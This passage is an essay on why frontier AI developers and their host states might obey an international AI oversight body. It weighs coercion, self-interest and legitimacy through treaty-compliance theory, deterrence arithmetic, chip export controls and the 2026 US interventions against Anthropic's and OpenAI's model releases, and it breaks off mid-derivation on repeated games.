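# What Would Make Frontier AI Developers Defer to an International Oversight Body

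## What an international AI body would ask for, and three reasons to obey it

International oversight of frontier AI means giving an institution that answers to many states some authority over the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, no international body can make a frontier developer admit inspectors, change a model or stop a training run. During 2026, however, heads of government and the chiefs of leading labs called for international oversight in some form. International institutions have no police force of their own, so there is an old question about why anyone would obey them.

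### One order and the people who must obey it

Suppose an international oversight body orders a California company to delay a release until the body's inspectors have tested the model. A treaty binds the states that join it, so legally the order goes to the United States, and the company has no direct obligation to the body. The US government has to turn the order into something that binds the company, such as a licence condition or an instruction from a regulator that can impose fines. It also has to admit the inspectors and decide what they may see of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are among the company's most valuable secrets. Then the company's managers have to delay the launch, and its engineers have to give the inspectors the real model rather than a tamer version.

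The host state, meaning the state whose law and force the developer is directly subject to, has most of the power in this chain. The US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. By mid-July, it had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). No international institution has done anything comparable.

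Yet current American policy has no ready procedure for passing on a foreign body's order. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime.

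The instruction to wait can fail because the host state never joins the treaty, joins but passes no law, or passes a law but doesn't enforce it, or because the company cheats. The state and the company may also have different reasons for complying. A company might obey its government because it fears a fine, while the government obeys the body because it wants rival states to follow the same rule. The company could then comply without having any opinion of the body, but a company that resents an order can lobby its government to refuse it, so its opinion may matter even where it has no legal say. If the developer is a state project, no regulator stands between the body and the people training the model, and the state would be policing itself.

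### Compliance, deference and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason. Deference is narrower. An actor defers when it follows a body's decision because the body made it, even though the actor would have decided otherwise. Effectiveness is how much the body reduces the danger its founders set it up to reduce, compared with having no such body.

Compliance can be much more common than deference, as some invented figures show. In this example, the body rules that every developer must allow 14 days of testing before a release. Over a year developers release 50 models and allow the 14 days for 48 of them, a compliance rate of 96 per cent. But for 45 of those models the developers would have tested for at least 14 days anyway. Developers had to change their plans to comply in only five cases, and in two of the five the developer released early. Of the three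 developers that did wait, one feared a fine from its own government, another wanted the body's certificate to show to customers, and the third deferred to the body, the only case of deference in the 50 releases.

The figures do not yet measure effectiveness. If the inspectors' tests miss a dangerous capability, the deferring developer releases the same dangerous model two weeks later. A stricter body might demand 60 days of testing and get 30 from a developer that would otherwise have allowed five. That body would record a violation despite gaining 25 extra days of testing, and a ranking by compliance rate would place it below the first body.

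Deference matters most when the inspectors and the developer honestly disagree. A developer that thinks its model is dangerous already has its own reasons to hold it back. If only the inspectors think the model is dangerous, the developer will obey an order to withhold it only if something outweighs its own judgement that the model can be released. That could be fear, the prospect of a reward, or the belief that the decision belongs to someone else.

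### Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy

The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), sorted the reasons for following a rule into these three. An actor may fear punishment, may see the rule as in its own interest, or may feel that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Hurd was writing about states, and he thought his discipline took the first two reasons seriously but paid little attention to the third. The scheme carries over to companies, but Hurd treats each state as a single actor that can "feel" bound by a rule, an assumption he admits is contentious. It is just as contentious for a company, where the lawyers may fear the fine while the safety team thinks the inspectors are right.

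Under coercion, the company delays its launch because someone stronger will otherwise hurt it. The rule matters to the company only because it identifies which conduct brings a penalty. Hurd expects a system built on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and to get little compliance when the enforcer is not watching.

If the company obeys out of self-interest, it delays its launch because it expects to be better off by waiting. The test may catch a flaw before it leads to a lawsuit, or the rule may hold back rivals too. The company complies as long as it benefits, but in Hurd's account, self-interested actors keep recalculating and are ready to leave as soon as they expect more from an alternative.

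Legitimacy, in Hurd's sense, is an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or an institution. The belief may rest on what the rule requires, or on who made it and by what procedure. Hurd is describing what the actor believes and makes no claim that the institution deserves it, so "perceived legitimacy" is the safer term. The belief can also lead to disobedience, since a lab convinced that its own safety rules are the right ones might break the body's rules on principle.

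Coercion and self-interest are harder to tell apart than they look, because the same arithmetic drives both. Hurd describes an actor that weighs the gain from going ahead against the punishment multiplied by its probability. Call the gain from an early release *G*, the fine *F* and the chance of having to pay it *p*. The company waits when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a two-week head start is worth $50 million to a company and the fine for releasing early is $400 million. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the expected fine is $40 million, so the company releases. At 20 per cent, it is $80 million, so the company waits. A company that cares only about money would behave the same way if the fine were replaced with a reward for waiting of equal expected value. The difference, in Hurd's account, is that coercion leaves an actor worse off than before, even if it gives in for prudent reasons,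 while self-interest leaves it better off than any other available option would.

A company that obeys because it sees the body as legitimate may still calculate whether obeying serves its interests, but it has come to define those interests partly by the rule, a process Hurd calls internalisation. The three reasons are ideal types that seldom occur alone, and one can grow out of another. Hurd acknowledges, for example, that many governments that people now accept as legitimate began by force.

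### Two hard cases

Making computing power conditional on inspection can be a threat or an offer, depending on what the developer would have had otherwise. If a chip maker has always sold to a developer, and the host state now makes further sales conditional on letting the body's inspectors in, the developer stands to lose chips it would otherwise have had, so this is a threat. If the body instead runs a shared pool of computing power and opens it only to developers that accept inspection, this is an offer, because a developer that refuses is exactly where it would have been if the body had never existed.

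Coercion and self-interest become harder to tell apart over time. After ten years in the pool, the developer has built its research around it, and expulsion would hurt as much as an embargo. Expulsion is a loss compared with last year, but compared with a world without the body, it only ends a benefit the developer would never have had. Hurd's "beforehand" does not settle how far back to look. A workable test is to ask whether the benefit would exist if nobody had a demand to make. The chip maker would go on selling, so blocking the sales is coercion. The pool exists only as part of the bargain, so however much expulsion hurts, shutting out a developer that breaks its side belongs under self-interest.

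The test also identifies threats disguised as benefits. Suppose a group of states closes its markets to any model without the body's certificate. This is coercion, even though the certificate looks like a benefit of membership, because the markets would otherwise have stayed open. Coercion and self-interest still overlap. Hurd counts an actor as self-interested when it takes its best available option, even if others have forcibly narrowed its options, and that describes a company that applies for the certificate after the markets close.

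Habit is the other difficult case. A developer may have sent every model for testing for ten years, with nobody there remembering a discussion about whether to. Hurd treats habit as a sign of legitimacy, because once a rule is internalised, compliance is automatic and only a breach takes special thought. But a routine can outlast the reason for it. A lawyer may have put testing on the release checklist in the first year out of fear of a fine, or testing may be so little trouble that no one has reconsidered it. Neither case requires anyone at the company to believe that the body has a right to decide. It seems better to leave habit unclassified until something interrupts it, such as an order that would cost a quarter's revenue. The managers probably held that belief if they then argue about how to comply, and probably did not if they ask for the first time whether they have to.

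### Reading the motive from the outside

Hurd argues that compliance rates cannot distinguish between the three reasons, because all three produce the same visible act. Hurd also rejects the test of looking for an actor that obeys a legitimate rule against its own interests. If the actor has internalised the rule, the rule has already changed what the actor takes its interests to be, so it will see no conflict.

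The test can survive in a modified form. An observer can fix the measure of interest before the order arrives and take it from something other than the actor's later account: the planned launch date, the revenue forecast, the company's own safety assessment of the model. An order that is costly by that measure is informative even if the managers afterwards describe obedience as what they wanted all along. Two other kinds of evidence help, namely what happens when enforcement lapses and what reasons actors give. The three motives lead to roughly these expectations:

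| Motive | A costly order arrives | Enforcement lapses | Reasons in internal discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actor obeys while the expected penalty exceeds the cost | Compliance falls | Fines and the chance of detection |
| Self-interest | The actor obeys while the benefits exceed the cost | Compliance holds while the benefits last | Customers, rivals, reputation |
| Perceived legitimacy | The actor tends to obey, or breaks the rule and tries to justify it | Compliance mostly holds | The body's right to decide |

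None of these fully separates the three motives. If a company keeps complying after a court suspends a regulator's power to fine, that suggests a motive other than coercion, but an observer still can't tell whether the company is acting for the benefits or out of conviction. To distinguish those two, the benefits would have to lapse as well. A company that expects the fines to return next year may also keep complying out of fear, which an observer could easily mistake for conviction.

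Stated reasons can be biased in either direction. Hurd notes that leaders may want to look like good international citizens or like hard-headed operators, and will describe their motives accordingly. Excuses can be more revealing, because an actor that breaks a rule but insists that it complied is treating the rule as something it must answer to, although this may be lip service. Hurd also suggests watching whether other centres of power come to an institution's aid when it is under threat. For an AI body, that would mean watching what other states and rival labs do when a large member defies it, though even if they defend it, they might be protecting a benefit rather than a principle.

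Hurd tests the approach on national borders. If coercion upheld them, borders that are undefended, or that the weaker side could not defend, would often be overrun. Canada could not stop an American invasion, and many of Western Europe's most fought-over frontiers are now largely undefended. Yet Hurd, writing in 1999, counts only one state, South Vietnam, eliminated by conquest since 1945. If self-interest upheld borders, governments would constantly recalculate whether to respect them. Hurd sees no sign that most governments do, which leaves legitimacy as the remaining explanation.

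The case against coercion as the reason states respect borders is strong. The case against self-interest is weaker. Hurd lists several reasons why conquest might reliably fail to pay, including disrupted trade and damage to a state's reputation. A government that had accepted those reasons long ago would not need to keep recalculating, so it would also look as if it took borders for granted. Hurd concedes that no available method gives a strictly compelling answer about which motive is at work. But that difficulty applies to every motive, so someone who claims that states or companies obey only from fear, or only for gain, has as much to prove as someone who claims that they obey from conviction.

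### Where things stood in December 2026

The United Nations has two AI governance institutions, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025, and neither can command anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise its work of providing evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last meeting under its current mandate. Secretary-General António Guterres presented the two institutions to the Security Council in September 2025 and cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as earlier cases in which states had answered a destabilising technology with rules and institutions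 (meeting transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). China has meanwhile promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries have signed its founding agreement, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

The most prominent request for something stronger came on 21 September 2026 in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. In it, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission urged UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not list a power to delay releases, and it mentions mandatory testing before deployment only as part of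 the safety protocols it asks companies to develop. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not. The absence of the United States and China is a serious gap because, by the UN panel's estimate, they have roughly 75 per cent and 15 per cent, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

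Two days after the call, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The proposals reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) are more modest than the rhetoric. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

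In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (*U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, 2025). His position was much the same in September 2026, when he said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which also records a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), though its ambassador told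 the Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology.

The United States objects to international authority, but the White House has since asked developers for outside checks at home. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House to accept independent audits and strengthen internal controls. Duball describes the result as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the labs agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

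Even the governments most open to cooperation have left the final decision to the host state. On 9 November, six of them, including France and Canada, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. In it, they promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. An inspector from an international body who wanted to delay a release in California would still have to persuade the US government first.

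## The case for coercion

Even if that inspector did persuade Washington, an advocate of coercion would ask how long the agreement could last. On this view, a developer holds back a lucrative model, or a state admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories, only as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking the rule. Governments change and rivals catch up, so restraint that seemed a minor concession when everyone signed can later require a large sacrifice. Unless the penalty is large enough to match, the rule will be broken at that point.

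### Why states keep most of their treaties

The obvious difficulty for this view is that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had concluded from this that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but rejected that conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

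A treaty's depth of cooperation, the equivalent of musical difficulty, is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The invented 14-day testing rule was shallow, because developers would have tested 45 of the 50 models for that long anyway. Downs and colleagues find that many celebrated treaties were shallow too. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them.

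A simple model shows why deeper treaties need more punishment. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The only penalty for cheating is that the other state returns to high tariffs for a time. If the states discount the future at 5 per cent per period, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. The violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, whether or not that loss is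 proportionate to the harm done to others.

Downs and colleagues' best real example for a release rule is probably the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to 30 times the limit. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, which nearly every owner fitted even though they were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could now detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Missing tanks are also much easier to detect than an illegal discharge at sea, so it is unclear from this case how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from detection. Downs and colleagues regard both as critical.

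The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the theory. They abolished a whole class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, without any provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaties may be shallower than they appear, because the Soviet political system whose plans would serve as the baseline had disappeared. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory hard to refute, since they can always say that a treaty that works without punishment was never deep. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They favour enforcement partly because governments know how to punish but have little idea how to change one another's preferences.

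### Violations that nobody planned

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were leading members of the group that Downs and colleagues were criticising. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that nobody can test whether states generally keep their word or keep it only when it suits them. It is unclear, for example, how much credit Iraq should get for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia in the years when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. They assume that states tend to comply, partly because that assumption is more useful to people who draft treaties. They also give three reasons to believe it: officials don't have time to recalculate every commitment, a treaty already reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it, and governments would be unlikely to word treaties so carefully if they felt free to ignore them.

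"On Compliance" traces most treaty violations to unclear rules, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the gases it covered. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Rich states also fail to comply fully. The United States and West Germany had both agreed to control exports that could aid nuclear weapons programmes, but Iraq's programme bought from suppliers in both countries.

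When rules are unclear, a government can believe it is complying with an agreement that its partner thinks it has broken. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules and found that it complied. The rules were secret, so Soviet lawyers could not check them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar assurances from Moscow. An AI developer that certifies its own model against its own reading of an international safety threshold would be in much the same position.

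Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions too costly and too hard to organise to be of much use, and they think treaties can survive a fair number of violations. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the missile treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Talking seems to have helped solve the problem, but Moscow also had something to lose, because Washington had tied progress on future arms agreements to resolving the dispute.

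Each side explains some violations better than the other. Punishment would not have produced gas statistics in a country with nobody to collect them. But Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced under the naval treaty of the 1920s, and neither confusion nor incapacity can explain that. Which side has the better explanation depends largely on what the rule requires. Chayes and Chayes probably have the better one for a duty to report large training runs, where most failures would come from vague definitions and late paperwork. Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about an order to the leading developer to give up a six-month lead, because that is a deep demand on a company with plenty of money and lawyers.

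### How large a penalty has to be

For a large company, a fine may be too small to meet the deterrence condition, *p* × *F* > *G*. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a company with $50 billion in annual revenue risks at most $1.5 billion. If punishment is certain, that fine deters any violation worth less than $1.5 billion, but if the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, it deters only violations worth less than $750 million.

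A forbidden release could easily be worth more than the maximum fine. If it raised the company's revenue by 10 per cent for a year, the gain, ignoring costs, would be $5 billion, so the company would release the model even if it were certain to be fined the maximum. With a 50 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, or 20 per cent of revenue, to deter the release.

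A fine also leaves the company with its gains. If a regulator could withdraw the model early enough to wipe out the gain, the company would profit only when it escaped punishment, and the condition would become

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

The same $1.5 billion fine would then deter the same $5 billion violation if the chance of punishment exceeded about 77 per cent. This is the best case for the regulator, because a real withdrawal would come after some customers had signed up, and perhaps after the model had done the damage the rule was meant to prevent.

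Other penalties can cost a company far more than a fine:

| Penalty | Rough cost to a company with $50 billion in revenue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine of 3 per cent | $1.5 billion, once | A regulator with jurisdiction |
| Suspension of all services for 18 days | About $2.5 billion, plus customers who do not return | The host state |
| Exclusion from markets that supply a quarter of revenue | $12.5 billion a year | The governments of those markets |
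| Loss of rented cloud computing | All revenue from models that run on it | Cloud companies and their governments |
| No new advanced chips | Little at first, then the ability to train competitive models | States along the chip supply chain |
| Loss of the licence to operate | All revenue in that country | The host state |

By this arithmetic, an 11-day shutdown of the company's services would cost it about as much as the maximum fine. But severe penalties are harder to carry out. A government whose hospitals and armed forces use a company's models would hurt itself by shutting them down, and the company knows that. The *p* in the formula is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the government then punishes the violation. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations but the government punishes only one in ten of those, *p* is 9 per cent. Deterring the $5 billion violation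 would then take a penalty of more than $55 billion, which is more than the company earns in a year. In the 1920s and 1930s, American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's naval violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively, so better inspection would have made little difference in those cases.

Penalties may also displace willing compliance, but someone who thinks that costly restraint depends on fear will not expect to lose much that way.

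### Chips as leverage

The most promising lever for an oversight body is computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and very few companies can make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Most of the finished computing power is also concentrated in the United States and China.

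Belfield would use this concentration both nationally and internationally. A government would let a company accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if the company accepted oversight. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Blocking sales that would otherwise go ahead is coercion, although Belfield presents access to chips as an incentive to take part.

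The United States already uses chips as leverage for its own purposes. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends its export controls to remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without taking delivery of them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance,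 or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. A data centre owner in Malaysia with no American shareholders may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next shipment of chips, and no international body has the power to force such a choice on anyone.

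As a model for an oversight body, though, the rule has a serious gap. A threat changes behaviour only if the target can avoid the penalty by complying. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot escape it by testing its models more carefully. To make chips a reason for obeying safety rules, the United States would have to promise to supply Chinese companies that passed inspection, and the companies would have to believe the promise. American policy has changed too often to make that easy. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, Washington relaxed its controls on some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It then tightened its controls again in November.

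The leverage could also shrink. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more and more computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres less important.

### Washington's interventions in 2026

A US order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a rare test of how frontier developers react to a host state's power. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

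Anthropic obeyed the directive even though it thought the government was wrong. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, and said the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would stop nearly all their new releases.

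About two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to receive Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Unlike the chip rule, this penalty ended when the company acted on the government's concern.

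The second intervention required only a request. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed but told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

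These episodes support the coercive view more clearly than most treaty records do. The companies gave up something valuable, one of them objected in public, and both complied quickly. The cost also went beyond lost sales. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors might value AI companies less if the government can delay their most important products. Washington still describes its testing programme as voluntary, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) says companies need to keep the government happy after what happened to Fable 5.

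Fear may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and objected that this order did not follow one. The company may have obeyed partly because it accepts that the decision belongs to the government, even when the government decides badly. OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the order to Anthropic. Neither company had good reason to think it could refuse without consequences, and the behavior of a company that did would be more informative.

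### Who could coerce the United States

The levers described so far all belong to states, and the strongest belong to the United States, which also hosts most of the companies that an oversight body would need to restrain. An agency could threaten to cut off a country that imports its chips, but not the country whose companies design them and whose government decides who may buy them. Altman's proposal for an international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage, has this problem because the United States would lead the forum, according to Axios. Chayes and Chayes, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, count it against sanctions in general that only major powers can impose them on their own.

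One possible answer is that the United States does not control the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs. In principle, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withhold supplies if the United States defied an oversight body. But both governments depend on the United States for defence, so it is hard to imagine them trying. An embargo would also not affect the chips that American companies already have.

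More plausibly, the United States and China could coerce each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement along these lines in 2025. A coalition led by the two countries would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that everyone stayed below it. The draft calls for strict verification because the members distrust each other. Downs and colleagues' tariff model suggests how such a deal could hold without a world police force. If either country cheated, the other would resume its own training, and each would comply as long as it feared a renewed race more than it wanted a secret lead.

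The small membership would help. Downs and colleagues suggest that states may sometimes have to choose between a deep agreement among a few and a shallow one among many, and two countries with most of the relevant computing power could achieve a good deal by themselves. But the threat of a renewed race is unequal. A country with 75 per cent of the computing power has less to fear from it than one with 15 per cent, so it has less reason to comply. For the threat to work on the United States, the balance would have to be closer, or American leaders would have to believe that a race endangered them even if they were winning it.

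The United States would also have a say in the penalties. Downs and colleagues describe how governments set the penalties in trade agreements high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let themselves cheat when powerful industries demand it. An American president negotiating an AI treaty would expect similar demands from some of the country's most valuable companies, and would therefore have a strong reason to keep the penalties for defying the body low.

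Coercion therefore works best between the host state and the developer. If the United States joined an oversight body for reasons other than coercion, it could make its companies obey the body's orders, probably within hours. It could just as easily make them disobey. In August the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, a developer that feared Washington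 might have to turn the body's inspectors away.

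## The case for self-interest

Self-interest can lead the United States to comply even if no one is strong enough to force it. An American government might let inspectors into its companies because China admits the same inspectors, and a company might delay a launch because its rivals are delaying theirs. On this view, an oversight body can keep its members in compliance without being able to cut off their chip supply, as long as each member gains more from the arrangement than it could by breaking the rules.

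### Cooperation without a world police force

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) asked whether the economic institutions that the United States built after the Second World War could survive a decline in American dominance. He argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and that shared interests could keep them going and could produce new ones if those interests were important enough. Keohane agreed that dominance had helped to create the postwar institutions, but disagreed with a school of thought that held that such institutions needed a dominant power to sustain them.

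Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each actor's own plans happen to suit everyone else. Developers that would have tested for 14 days anyway were in harmony with the invented testing rule. Actors cooperate only when their plans conflict and they adjust them. Conflict is common even when everyone could gain. Freer trade may benefit every country overall, but it hurts some industries, and governments protect those industries at foreigners' expense. Similarly, a developer that releases a risky model early keeps the revenue but shares the risk with everyone.

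Institutions help mainly by changing what members know and how easily they can deal with one another. In Keohane's theory, according to the notes on the book at adambrown.info, they make legitimate bargains easier and illegitimate ones harder. For example, a state that raised a tariff under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, risked retaliation. An AI body would give its members one place to bargain and, if its inspectors were good, reliable information about what their rivals were doing.

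The legal scholar Andrew Guzman went further in *How International Law Works* (2008) and assumed that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law. He still found three reasons for them to comply, which the political scientist Thompson summarises as reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating too), retaliation (the fear that others will punish the violator) and reputation (the need to look trustworthy to future partners). Retaliation is a form of coercion. Reciprocity belongs under self-interest, because partners restrain themselves only as part of the agreement, and a state that cheats loses that benefit of membership. The threat of a renewed race between the United States and China therefore supports the case for self-interest at least as well as it supports the case for coercion.

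Reciprocity works best between two parties. If one of 20 members secretly trains a forbidden model, the other 19 can resume their own training in response, but they would endanger one another as well as the cheater. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) points out that Guzman concedes that neither reciprocity nor retaliation is particularly effective in treaties with many members. Compliance with such treaties would therefore depend mostly on reputation. But the political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state has several reputations rather than one. A government that cheated on an AI agreement might find it harder to get another AI agreement and still have no trouble finding partners for trade or defence.

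### Three problems that look alike

How much an institution has to do depends on what its members could gain by breaking its rules. In the example below, two developers each decide whether to follow a rule. The numbers are invented and show how well one developer does under each combination of choices, with higher numbers being better.

| Type of problem | Both follow the rule | It breaks the rule alone | Both break the rule | It follows the rule alone |
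|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assurance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Agreeing on a common format for reporting AI incidents is a coordination problem. A company that uses its own format gains nothing and makes its reports useless to others. Once the oversight body has picked a format, it hardly needs inspectors to enforce it.

In an assurance problem, each developer would rather hold back than race, provided that the other holds back too. But holding back alone is the worst outcome, so doubt about the other developer can start a race that neither wants. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to it and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. An oversight body could solve this problem with information alone, by convincing each developer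 that the other is very likely to comply.

In a prisoner's dilemma, information about a rival is not enough to make a developer hold back. The developer does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0) and also if its rival holds back (5 instead of 3). If it has proof that the rival has stopped, it knows it can get 5 by cheating. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

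### When restraint pays

Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that cheats in one round loses its rival's restraint in later rounds. Suppose the two developers face the same choice every six months, and each will race for ever once the other has cheated. Let *T* be the gain from cheating once, *R* the payoff per round from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff per round when both race. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the current one, so that at *d* = 0.9 a payoff six months away counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

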